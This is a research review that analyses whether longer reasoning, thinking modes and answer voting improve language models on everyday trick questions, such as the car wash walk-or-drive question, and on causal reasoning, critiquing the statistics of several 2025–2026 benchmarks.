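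Voting can also reduce accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that a vote among 64 samples lowered small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems it examined, because the models' most common answer was wrong. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the models' uncertainty about individual tokens predicted which problems to vote on. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) tested questions that require inferring things a video doesn't show directly. A vote among three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for a single ordinary call. The runs often shared a mistake, such as counting the same person twice across two shots. The difference is only about a point, so the result is better evidence that voting didn't help than that it hurt.

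Voting can help more when errors are occasional. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the simple prompts correctly in a single attempt. But when they made 16 attempts, four at each of four similar prompts, their chance of getting all 16 right averaged only 86%. If a model answers a prompt correctly 83% of the time, a vote among five attempts raises its chance of success to 96%. Such errors may be less common on other prompts, because Kelly and colleagues chose ones that at least one model had failed in four attempts.

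Better ways of choosing among answers could achieve more than voting. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, a Microsoft study, ran nine models on eight tasks, usually five times each. They note that they didn't test social or commonsense reasoning, but four of the tasks were outside mathematics and classic algorithm problems:

- In calendar planning, reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 met all the constraints at least 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for ordinary models such as GPT-4o. Reasoning models used more tokens as the constraints became tighter, but their accuracy still fell.
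- In mazes described in text, o1 and o3-mini got about 80%, and the others 40–50%. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than Llama 3.1 405B, an ordinary model. Choosing the best of five answers raised most models by 15 to 25 points.
- In questions about the relative positions of places on a map, o1 led with 83.8%, but the differences between models were fairly small.
- On GPQA Diamond, reasoning models were over 25 points less accurate in chemistry and biology than in physics, although they used the most tokens on chemistry.

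The best-of-five scores come from a perfect selector that knows the answers, so they are an upper limit. They can be very misleading on multiple-choice tests, because five random guesses among four options would include the right answer 76% of the time. GPT-4o's best-of-five score on GPQA was 3.5 points below the best reasoning model's average, or about 74%, given that the best reasoning models scored 76% to 78%. That score is therefore weak evidence for Balachandran and colleagues' conclusion that an ordinary model is very likely to produce a correct line of reasoning in one of its attempts. The calendar results are better evidence, because a model is unlikely to guess a meeting time that satisfies every constraint.

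Real selectors also make mistakes. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) studied selectors that can replace the most common answer with another one on competition mathematics problems. Often none of the samples contained the right answer, so no selector could have chosen it. Methods that generated new answers corrected some wrong majority answers but also replaced some correct ones with wrong answers.

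## Does thinking mode help with everyday trick questions?

There is little evidence that thinking mode helps much with everyday trick questions. Newer models score far higher on them than older ones, but in the two main tests, turning thinking on or raising the effort level changed a model's score by only a few points, and sometimes lowered it.

### One hundred questions with thinking on and off

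*BrainBench*, from March 2026, has 20 categories of five questions, and each category targets one shortcut. In one question, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 meters along the shore, and the owner asks whether to walk or sail. The intended answer is to sail, because the boat has to get there too, like the car in the car wash question, even though the short distance suggests walking. In another, someone whose internet is down asks whether to google the troubleshooting steps or call the provider, and the intended answer is to call.

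Models received each question with no other instructions and answered in their own words, and another model judged the answers. Two of the eight models ran with thinking both off and on, in English and in a Chinese translation. Each cell shows accuracy with thinking off, then on.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7, 74.0 | 70.7, 65.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3, 80.3 | 83.3, 80.0 |

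*BrainBench* calls the English gains of 3.3 and 3.0 points a modest benefit, but doesn't mention that thinking lowered both models' scores in Chinese, by 5.0 and 3.3 points. Averaged over the two languages, both models did slightly worse with thinking on.

The English gains could easily be due to chance. They amount to 10 more correct responses out of 300 for GPT-5.4 and 9 more for Claude Opus 4.6. Based on how much the change varied between categories, the standard error is at least 2.7 points for each model. The pooled gain for the two models is 3.2 points, with a standard error of at least 2.2, so it still isn't clearly different from zero.

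### Changes by category

The paper's other claim about thinking is that its effect depends on the type of question. These are the changes in English for seven of the categories, in percentage points:

| Category | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Social intent (a request or sarcasm that the model may take literally) | +26.7 | +33.3 |
| Answer stated in the question | +20.0 | +20.0 |
| Broken device | +6.7 | +20.0 |
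| Implicit physical constraint (the boat) | +13.3 | −6.7 |
| Scope trick (such as "exactly" against "at least") | +13.3 | −20.0 |
| Naive physics | −26.7 | 0.0 |
| Negation | −13.3 | 0.0 |

These numbers look large because the categories have so few questions. In a category of five, a 20-point change is equivalent to one question going from always wrong to always right.

The results in *BrainBench* also list only 300 responses per model, although the paper says each model answered every question ten times, which would make 1,000. The percentages fit three runs, since three runs of five questions make 15 responses, each worth 6.7 points, and every change in the table is a multiple of that. With ten runs, every change would be a multiple of 2 points, so a change of 26.7 would be impossible.

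The difference also affects the paper's consistency score, the share of questions that a model gets right in every run. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time has a 51% chance of getting it right three times in a row, but only an 11% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. The reported consistency scores, 63% to 74% for these two models, are therefore probably higher than ten runs would have given. Thinking raised GPT-5.4's consistency only from 63% to 64%, so most of its extra correct responses came on questions it still sometimes got wrong.

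*BrainBench* attributes the losses to overthinking, but the two models' losses were mostly in different categories. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 points on scope tricks, where GPT-5.4 gained 13.3. GPT-5.4 had a large loss on naive physics, and Claude Opus 4.6 had no similar loss there. Of the 12 categories with published changes, circular dependency was the only one where both models got worse, by one response each. If overthinking depended on the type of question, we would expect the models' losses to overlap more.

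Social intent is the category where thinking mode is most likely to have a real effect, since both models improved a lot on it. An effect is also plausible because thinking gives a model that has taken a remark literally a chance to reconsider what the speaker wanted. Still, either model's gain could come from changes on just two of the five questions. Fifty more questions of this kind could settle the matter and would be fairly easy to write.

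Two other findings are better supported. With thinking off for both models, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4o by 31 points in English and almost 34 in Chinese, so the newer model's advantage doesn't depend on thinking mode, though it may still write more reasoning in its visible answers. GPT-4o's errors were also not random, because something in the questions on implicit physical constraints led it to the wrong answer. It got all 15 of those responses wrong, while guessing between walking and sailing would be right half the time.

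### Are the questions easy for people?

The paper calls its questions trivially easy for humans but acknowledges that it has no formal human baseline. Some of its answers are disputable. For example, someone with mobile data can google troubleshooting steps when the home connection is down, and a boat that needs repair may not be fit to sail. All eight models failed the same three questions in every run, and without human answers we can't tell whether the models share a weakness or the answer key is wrong.

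People who write easy questions tend to overestimate how easy they are. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues wrote 315 prompts that were supposed to need no expertise, then gave each one to four people, who got 80.3% right. The team dropped prompts that fewer than three of the four had solved. They then audited the remaining 251, along with the variants written for each, and removed 115 of them for problems such as ambiguity or an inaccurate reference answer. A similar audit of *BrainBench* might remove enough questions to change its scores by more than thinking mode did.

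SimpleBench, an older test of spatial, temporal and social reasoning with many trick questions, does have a human baseline. Its questions are multiple-choice with six options, and most are private. One public question, in *Simple Bench Public*, gives the average number of ice cubes someone puts into a frying pan per minute and asks how many whole cubes are left. Doing the arithmetic gives a wrong answer because the ice melts.

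An early version of the SimpleBench site put human scores at 90% or more. When the team tested nine people, the average was 83.7%. According to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's notes on the benchmark, each person answered 25 of 204 questions, so most questions had only one human answer. About 225 answers give a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way, even before allowing for differences between people. (The reported percentages don't quite match 25 equally weighted answers per person, so the real counts or weights must have varied.)

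Tabbit also lists a highest human score of 95.4%, which could be due to luck and so doesn't necessarily show what a careful person can achieve. If all nine people had a true accuracy of 83.7% and answered 25 questions each, the highest of their nine scores would be about 94% on average.

The people also had an advantage, because the testers warned them to expect wordplay and social traps and suggested about three minutes per question. The standard prompt for models, which Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* reproduces, only tells them that they "always pick the most realistic answer" and asks them to think step by step. This difference may not matter much, since scores rose only slightly when the SimpleBench team gave some models a prompt designed for this test.

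### Two years of top scores

Scores on SimpleBench are averages over five runs. The highest has more than doubled since 2024:

| Date | Top model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |

The first four scores appear on SimpleBench's own pages. Doroshenko, who tracks AI leaderboards in a newsletter, also recorded that Claude Fable took first place from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had 79.6%, in June. The September score comes from Tabbit's September 8 copy of the leaderboard, which lists GPT-6 Astra Pro second with 86.5%. On another page with the same figures, Tabbit warns that its editors could not recheck the original.

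If those figures are right, two models had passed the human average by September, but that average is too uncertain for the exact date to mean much. Gemini 3.1 Pro was already within the margin of error, and Claude Fable 5.1 is too. It is safer to say that the best models reached about the level of these nine people during 2026.

All of these leading models reason before answering, but each new model also differs from the last in its training data, its post-training and often its size, so the rise may not be due to longer reasoning alone. Scores vary between models even at the same effort setting. On the SimpleBench leaderboard of November 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 40.1% at high effort, o3 53.1%, GPT-5 56.7% and GPT-5.1 53.2%. "High" may mean a different number of tokens in each model, and the leaderboard doesn't give token counts.

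Long reasoning alone was not enough for earlier models to do well on trick questions. At high effort, o3-mini scored 22.8%, while GPT-4.5, a much larger model without trained reasoning, scored 34.5%. The final version of o1 did no better at high effort than o1-preview had.

### The same model at two settings

The November 2025 leaderboard includes two models at two settings each. It also has several reasoning models alongside ordinary relatives.

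| Comparison | Scores | Change |
|---|---|---|
| o1, medium and high effort | 36.7, 40.1 | +3.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 44.9, 46.4 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 and the reasoning model R1 | 18.9, 30.9 | +12.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 18.9, 30.7 | +11.8 |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking | 26.3, 39.6 | +13.3 |

The first two rows are the better evidence about tokens, and their gains are small. On a test of just over 200 questions, o1 gained 3.4 points, or about seven questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 1.5 points, or about three. Averaging five runs reduces the noise, but Claude's gain could still be due to chance, and o1's is borderline.

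Both comparisons also start from models that were already reasoning. With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still told to think step by step, so its row compares an ordinary chain of thought with a longer, trained one. A model made to answer immediately might do much worse, as GPT-5.4 did in ReasonLab.

The last three rows show gains of about 12 or 13 points, whereas reasoning models did worse than their starting models on Com²'s main set. This may be because these three reasoning models came from large laboratories with more elaborate post-training. The gains combine the effects of that training and the longer output it produces. DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 suggests how much training can do by itself. The updated model was still not a reasoning model, but it scored 27.2%, closing 8 of the 12 points between the original V3 and R1.

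No such comparison exists for the 2026 leaders. According to Tabbit, the leaderboard doesn't give token counts or full run conditions for its newer entries. Running one current model on the private questions with thinking off, at low effort and at high effort would be much better evidence of whether thinking helps than another top score.

### Effort levels on simple prompts in late 2026

Kelly and colleagues ran current models at several effort levels, but most of their prompts are not trick questions. Their main score is the share of four-prompt groups in which a model gets all 16 attempts right, which makes small improvements look large. If attempts are independent, raising accuracy per attempt from 97% to 99% raises this score from 61% to 85%.

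| Model | Lower effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 8.0 (no thinking) | 44.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.3 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 63.1 | 80.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.9 | 83.4 |

Low thinking effort gave Gemini 3.6 Flash 78% of its improvement. Two Gemini 4 models, Neon and Hydrogen, did as well at low effort as at their highest setting.

Over 70% of Gemini 4 Carbon's total improvement came from tasks such as rearranging strings and following formatting rules, where its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. It gained 3.1 points on images. That leaves an average gain of about 11 points on the remaining groups, which cover spatial problems, common sense, cause and effect, and implied meaning. Because the score is so strict, those 11 points could reflect a very small change in how often a single answer is right.

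The results are also only indirect evidence about trick questions, because Kelly and colleagues estimate that 8% of the wrong answers came from a model solving the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepting a false premise.

When thinking helped, it didn't always take many tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable of the 18 models, averaged only 204 thinking tokens per prompt at its highest effort, yet its score fell by 18 to 20 points at low effort. Gemini 4 Hydrogen averaged 13,775 tokens but passed 68.9% of the groups, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies count tokens differently, but those differences are too small to explain a nearly 70-fold gap.

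## Why does the obvious wrong answer survive long reasoning?

An obvious wrong answer can survive because a model's reasoning often focuses on the detail that suggested it and never covers the unstated fact that rules it out. Models have usually learned that fact, and in some tests, prompting them to state the goal or check feasibility first helps a lot. Longer reasoning also made distraction worse in several 2025 models, though some of that evidence has another explanation.

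The running example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The short distance is a shortcut to the wrong answer, since walking makes sense for most errands that close. A 50-meter version spread on social media in February 2026, after four chat assistants all recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly across repeated trials.

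### The pull of a short distance

Li and colleagues measured how strongly seven open models favored walking before they had written anything. They gave each model the question, added the label "Final:" where its answer would start, and calculated how likely the next word was to be "walk" or "drive". The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

score = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A score of 0 means the two words are equally likely. At +4.9, "walk" is about 134 times as likely as "drive", and at −2.1, "drive" is about 8 times as likely as "walk".

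Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the car wash question. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, preferred driving in all six.

A test of what drove these preferences varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, for both the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop. Walking makes sense if the coffee shop is nearby, and driving does if it is far away. Driving to the car wash is right at any distance because the car must be there, so a model that had worked this out would score below zero, favoring driving, at every distance.

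| Model | Coffee, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Coffee, first distance favoring "drive" | Car wash, first distance favoring "drive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | None up to 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

In every model, the car wash scores fell as distance increased, much as the coffee scores did, but from a lower starting point. Li and colleagues conclude that the hidden requirement shifts the curve by a roughly constant amount and doesn't settle the decision. The models treat the need for the car as one consideration in favor of driving, and a short enough distance outweighs it.

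GPT-OSS-120B's correct answer, like the other models' wrong ones, seems to reflect its existing preference more than the requirement. It had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 meters away. The requirement lowered its score by 2.5 on average, a smaller drop than in four of the six models that failed.

"Roughly constant" overstates how steady the gap between the curves is for some models. In Qwen3-8B, the gap is 8.8 at 10 meters but averages 4.9. The reported correlations between the curves, all at least 0.80, are also weak evidence of a shared shape, because any two steadily falling curves correlate strongly. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on a constant shift. Six models switched from "walk" to "drive" as the car wash got farther away, and distance shouldn't change the answer if a model has taken into account that the car needs to be there.

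These scores measure a model's initial preference, which might not affect its final answer. GPT-OSS-20B's scores favored walking to the coffee shop even at 100 kilometers, though the model would surely not recommend that in a written answer. One of the two follow-up scenarios also has a disputable answer. The choice is whether to walk or drive to a tire shop with a flat tire, and "drive" counts as correct, though driving on a flat can ruin the wheel.

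### Answers in writing

Li and colleagues also had 14 models write answers to 142 questions with hidden requirements. Models did worst when some object had to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. They averaged 61.5% on those questions and between 82% and 93% on the other four kinds. Five of the models took both tests:

| Model | "Drive" preferred before writing (18 prompts) | Written answers right, object must be there |
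|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1 | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 54.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 78.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0 | 41.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16 | 31.7% |

The first four models almost never preferred driving before they wrote anything, yet they got 42% to 78% of the questions right when they answered in writing. GPT-OSS-120B showed the opposite pattern. The two tests use different questions, so the table doesn't prove that writing changed the models' answers, but the initial preference poorly predicts the final answer.

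A right answer doesn't show that a model applied the requirement, either. A model that always gives the safer answer, "drive", will be right about washing the car, but it will also say "drive" when the errand is to buy a gift card at the car wash and walking is fine. Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by as little as one word, such as "couch" and "lamp", so that the requirement applies to only one question in each pair. Human raters had to agree on the answer to each question.

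| Model | Right when an object must be there (16 questions) | Cautious choice when no requirement applies (100 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28% | 39% |

The raters made the cautious choice in 10% of cases where no requirement applied. All ten models did so more often, so an ordinary accuracy score overstates how well they spot requirements. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, never missed a requirement that was there, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually applied one that wasn't there.

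Li and colleagues write that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem. That is true of GPT-5.4, but two of the ten models they tested got every question of this type right and two more got 96%. They ran each model only at its provider's default reasoning setting, so some of the difference in scores may come from how much each one reasoned.

### Noticing the problem and carrying on

The car wash question contains a single misleading number. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 impossible tasks with an average of six such numbers each. In one, someone has to move 300 kilograms of sand over 120 meters using a funnel with an open outlet, at no more than 8 kilograms and 8 yuan per trip. The question asks for the number of trips, the cost and the best staffing. The right response is to point out that the sand would run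 out of the funnel. Other tasks involve paying a supermarket with arcade tokens, or studying the day after tomorrow to raise the score on an exam from the day before yesterday.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. Models failed more often on items that contained more numbers, and this held within each of the four kinds of trap. However, the study compared different items instead of adding numbers to the same one, so the items with more numbers may also have been harder in other ways.

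The low scores on SaliTrap are partly a result of how its questions were chosen. A question was kept only if it made a strong model fail, and many of those that didn't were rewritten. The four models used for this selection (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) are also among the 12 tested. As the paper acknowledges, SaliTrap exposes weaknesses and doesn't estimate how often these failures occur in everyday use.

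Some models identified the problem early and then did the calculation anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0% of its responses and Kimi-K2 in 42.4%. Wu and colleagues also report compliance rates of 86.2% and 81.8% for cases where the two models had identified the trap, but those rates exclude every case where a model identified the trap and refused. Including those cases lowers both rates to about 56%.

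Complying can be a reasonable response. A model might reply that the funnel won't hold sand but a bucket of the same capacity would take 38 trips. Many users would find that more helpful than a refusal, but it could easily count as a failure under SaliTrap's rules.

The scoring also makes SaliTrap a poor test of whether long reasoning helps. The judge, another language model, looks for signs of awareness in the first 30% of the response, counting any visible chain of thought as part of the response. A model fails if it starts calculating and only later identifies the task as impossible, even though this is how extra tokens would be expected to help. The published rates imply that DeepSeek-R1 recognized the trap late in about 17% of its responses. If all of those responses ended with a correct objection and counted as successes, its score would rise from 23.8% to about 41%. A model that hides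 its reasoning can start calculating and then correct itself without the judge seeing it.

### Lacking knowledge or failing to apply it

A model might recommend the funnel because it hasn't learned that sand runs through funnels, or because it has learned this but doesn't use it. More reasoning is unlikely to supply the missing knowledge, but a few extra tokens in the right place might be enough to get the model to use what it has already learned.

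Wu and colleagues tested this by removing the story and asking only about the fact, such as whether a funnel can hold loose sand. They asked each of four models about every item on which it had noticed the trap but complied anyway. The models got the fact right between 90.1% (Kimi-K2) and 96.5% (GLM-5.1) of the time.

That is strong evidence about those cases but not about failures in general. The original responses had already mentioned the problem, so it would be surprising if the models couldn't identify it when asked directly. Cases where the response never mentioned the problem are more informative, and they make up most of the failures for some models. The test also needs some questions where rejection is the wrong answer, because otherwise a model that rejects everything would get a perfect score.

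The car wash question provides better evidence, though only for one model. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with no other instructions, and it failed every time. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, and the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. The follow-up question is leading, as Jo notes, but it doesn't supply any facts about car washes, so the model already had the information it needed and hadn't used it.

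### What the tokens say

Jo then tested which instructions would make the model use that knowledge. The STAR framework (situation, task, action, result), which is used to answer job interview questions, made the model write down its goal before recommending anything.

| Added instructions | Right answers | Median response time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 4.6 seconds |
| A role as an expert advisor | 0 of 20 | 7.6 seconds |
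| The role, plus facts about the user and where the car is parked | 6 of 20 | 8.8 seconds |
| The role, plus STAR | 17 of 20 | 7.9 seconds |
| The role, STAR and the facts | 19 of 20 | 9.1 seconds |

The second and fourth rows nearly separate the effect of the tokens' content from the effect of their number. The expert role made responses longer, and the model used the extra length to give reasons for walking. With STAR, responses took about the same time and 85% were right. Response time is only a rough substitute for a token count, but a 0.3-second difference is unlikely to explain an 85-point gain.

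Many of the wrong answers included additional reasons to walk, such as saving fuel. Zhao and colleagues found something similar on factual questions, where a model made up details to support an early guess. In about a tenth of the failures, the model acknowledged that the car had to be at the car wash but still recommended walking.

According to Jo, the model's answer depends on the line in which it states its task. In all 17 successes that line was about getting the car to the car wash, and in all three failures it was about the person. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a model that was already going to say "drive" would probably also describe the task in terms of the car. A much better test would be to write the task line for the model, once about the car and once about the person, and see whether the answer changes.

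The benefit may not carry over to longer prompts. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested the same STAR instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking mode off. With only these instructions, the model answered correctly 100 times out of 100. With the instructions inside the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product, it was right 0 times out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another.

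Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it has reasoned. In one response from a separate manual test, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", then worked out that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. But in the 20 failures with the first profile, the model never mentioned the need for the car, so it wasn't reasoning correctly after a hasty answer. The long prompt also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words and cast the model as a job candidate, and either could have caused the failures. The follow-up didn't test the new model without STAR, so it is unclear how much of the 100% was due to STAR.

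Wu and colleagues tried three feasibility prompts on all of SaliTrap. The table gives the percentage of traps avoided.

| Added prompt | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 13.4 |
| First check that the tools, materials and conditions suit the task | 57.4 | 42.5 |
| Warning that the question may contain an impossible premise | 47.8 | 34.7 |
| Fixed steps: a one-sentence verdict on feasibility, then explain and stop, or continue | 43.8 | 32.1 |

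All three helped a lot. The rigid step-by-step check helped least, though not because the models overlooked the problem. Under that check, GLM-5.1 carried out the task without objection in only 0.2% of its responses, but avoided the trap in fewer than half. Wu and colleagues suggest that the format sometimes produced a perfunctory verdict that the model then ignored. Another possible reason is that the check required a verdict in the first sentence and reasoning afterwards, much as the interview prompt asked for the answer first.

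SaliTrap contains only impossible tasks, so a prompt that made models more cautious on every question would also raise the score. Li and colleagues checked for this on their 100 pairs by measuring how much more often models chose the cautious option when a requirement applied than when none did. With "think step by step", that difference changed by at most 1.3 points in any of four models. Prompts to list the necessary conditions or break down the goal did little better. Of the 12 results, the only statistically reliable gain was 4.1 points, for DeepSeek R1 with the goal prompt. A fourth prompt, which told the models to imagine that the most salient thing in the question was missing, made R1 choose the cautious option 31 points more often when caution wasn't needed.

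These results seem to contradict Jo's 85-point gain. GPT-5.4 missed the requirement in about 8% of the cases where one applied, all of them questions like the car wash, and the goal prompt fixed only about a twentieth of those misses. The answer format may explain the difference. Li and colleagues had models put their choice on the first line, so any reasoning in the visible response came too late to affect it. DeepSeek R1 reasons before its visible answer, which would explain why only it improved. But GPT-OSS-120B also reasons first, and it got 5.6 points worse with the same prompt, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

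A larger token budget doesn't reliably fix the problem either. In the earlier test of Qwen3-8B on the car wash question, thinking mode made almost no difference once the model had enough tokens to finish.

### Distractors and longer reasoning

If a model spends its extra tokens on the misleading detail, longer reasoning could lower its accuracy. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to test this in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. In the simplest, the model has to say how many fruits it has when it has an apple and an orange, and a friend's riddle gives a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious apple and a navel orange. The answer is always two. Some versions include up to five distracting statements about probabilities, and others include snippets of Python code.

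They varied reasoning length in two ways. First, they requested a token budget, with phrases from "don't think" to "ultrathink", and compared average accuracy at each budget. Second, they let the model choose the length, sampled five answers to each question, and ranked them from shortest to longest.

| Distractors | Model | Requested budget raised | Model's own length, short to long |
|---|---|---|---|
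| Mathematics | Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% down to 85–90% | Similar fall |
| Mathematics | o3 | Stable | Slight fall |
| Mathematics | DeepSeek R1 | No comparable fall | 70% down to 30% with five distractors |
| Python code | Claude Opus 4 | Nearly 100% down to about 80% | Smaller fall |
| Python code | o3 | Rise | Rise with one distractor, unclear with more |
| Python code | DeepSeek R1 | No clear change | No clear change |

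In the reasoning that Gema and colleagues read, models focused on the distractors, considered the simple answer, and then went back to the distractors. The models also tried to use every piece of information in the prompt, which is a good approach to most questions because people rarely include a probability for no reason.

A familiar framing can mislead a model in the same way. One question begins like the birthday paradox, with a room of people and a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, but asks only how many rooms there are. Models often recognized the paradox and applied its mathematics. When the prompt requested a reasoning budget, adding distractors made the models more accurate, especially o3, probably because the paradox became harder to recognize.

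Their grade-prediction task is closer to everyday judgment. The model was given a student's hours of study and sleep, stress level and other habits, and predicted a grade from 0 to 10. Study time was by far the best predictor of grades in the data, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and they became less accurate. Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 also got worse with larger requested reasoning budgets, but Qwen3-32B improved and the other four models showed no clear trend.

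When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their actual grades, nearly all of the decline disappeared. So longer reasoning did harm mainly when the models had to rely on their own assumptions about what affects grades. They assumed that sleep and stress do, which is plausible, but both mattered little in this set of students. A person who thought about the question for a long time might make the same mistake.

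Like SaliTrap, these tasks are not typical, because Gema and colleagues designed them to find failures. On standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant sentences added, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer.

### Could confusion cause both the length and the error?

A distractor may confuse a model and cause it both to write more and to answer wrongly, just as an attempt at a mathematics problem may run longer because it is going badly. In that case, the extra tokens might do no harm. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models write more on harder problems, whether or not they were trained to reason.

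The objection is serious for the results where models chose their own length, because ranking answers to the same question doesn't rule it out. DeepSeek R1's fall from 70% to 30%, the largest in the counting tasks, appeared only in this comparison.

This objection applies much less to the results with requested budgets, where every question appears at every budget, so confused attempts can't collect at one end of the scale. Claude Opus 4's accuracy still declines on the counting and grade tasks under these conditions, so the decline is unlikely to be due to confusion alone. Ghosal and colleagues also imposed length when they found that mathematics accuracy eventually fell.

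But requesting a budget changes more than the number of tokens. A prompt to "ultrathink" suggests that the question is hard, which could itself make a model less likely to answer "two". The lowest budget also turned thinking mode off in the Claude models, so part of the decline may come from switching modes. Researchers could avoid the first problem by cutting off or extending the reasoning without telling the model.

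*Lost in the Noise* (2026) repeated the comparison of short and long answers on four other benchmarks. Without distractors, longer answers were more accurate on two of them and less accurate on the other two. With distractors that closely resembled relevant information, longer answers were less accurate on all four, for every model tested. Distractors therefore change the relationship between length and accuracy, but the results don't show that length causes the errors, because this study also ranked five answers by length, and distractors may produce more confused attempts.

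Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and whether the strongest models of late 2026 would show the same decline with a larger requested budget is unclear. Newer models have improved on the original trap. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every car-wash-type question correctly. The newest models tested on SaliTrap, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, date from April 2026 and still failed about half of its items, but those items were chosen because similar models had failed them.

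## Does longer reasoning help with cause and effect?

Reasoning before answering helps a lot with causal questions that state every rule and number the answer requires. It helps less when a model has to stick closely to a passage, and there is little good evidence on questions that depend on everyday knowledge of cause and effect. Most experiments compare reasoning with no reasoning, but one raised the effort level of two models that were already reasoning. One model improved and the other got worse.

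### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025) illustrates them with students who drink coffee before a test. Some invented numbers show how the levels differ.

Suppose 200 students take a test, and 100 of them are keen. Beforehand, 80 of the keen students and 20 of the others drink coffee. Coffee makes a difference to only a few of them:

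| | Pass either way | Pass only with coffee | Fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 keen students | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 other students | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Within each group, assume that these proportions are the same for students who drink coffee and students who don't.

- **Association: do coffee drinkers pass more often?** Among the 100 coffee drinkers, 72 of the 80 keen students and 10 of the 20 others pass, for a total of 82. Among the 100 who don't drink coffee, 16 keen students and 32 others pass, for a total of 48. The gap is 34 points.
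- **Intervention: would making everyone drink coffee raise the pass rate?** If everyone drinks it, 90 keen students and 50 others pass, or 70%. If nobody does, 80 and 40 pass, or 60%. Coffee adds 10 points. The other 24 points of the gap arise because keen students drink more coffee.
- **Counterfactual: Bob drank coffee and passed. Would he have failed without it?** Of the 82 students who drank coffee and passed, 8 keen students and 2 others needed the coffee. The chance that Bob is one of them is 10 in 82, or about 12%.

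All three questions are rule-given, so answering them requires no knowledge of coffee. Each answer also depends on intermediate results, like the carries in long multiplication, so writing out the steps should help at every level.

Without the numbers, answering the question about Bob would require knowledge of what caffeine does and an estimate of how close he was to failing. Reasoning might bring up relevant facts, but there is nothing to calculate and no way to check the answer.

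### When the question states every rule

CLadder, released in 2023, is a widely used test whose questions state the rules. According to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), CLadder's makers started from causal graphs, had a program compute the answers, and translated the questions into English. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) calls the setting closed because each question supplies both the graph and the numbers. In the original experiments, GPT-4 got 70.4% of the yes-or-no questions right with a structured chain of thought.

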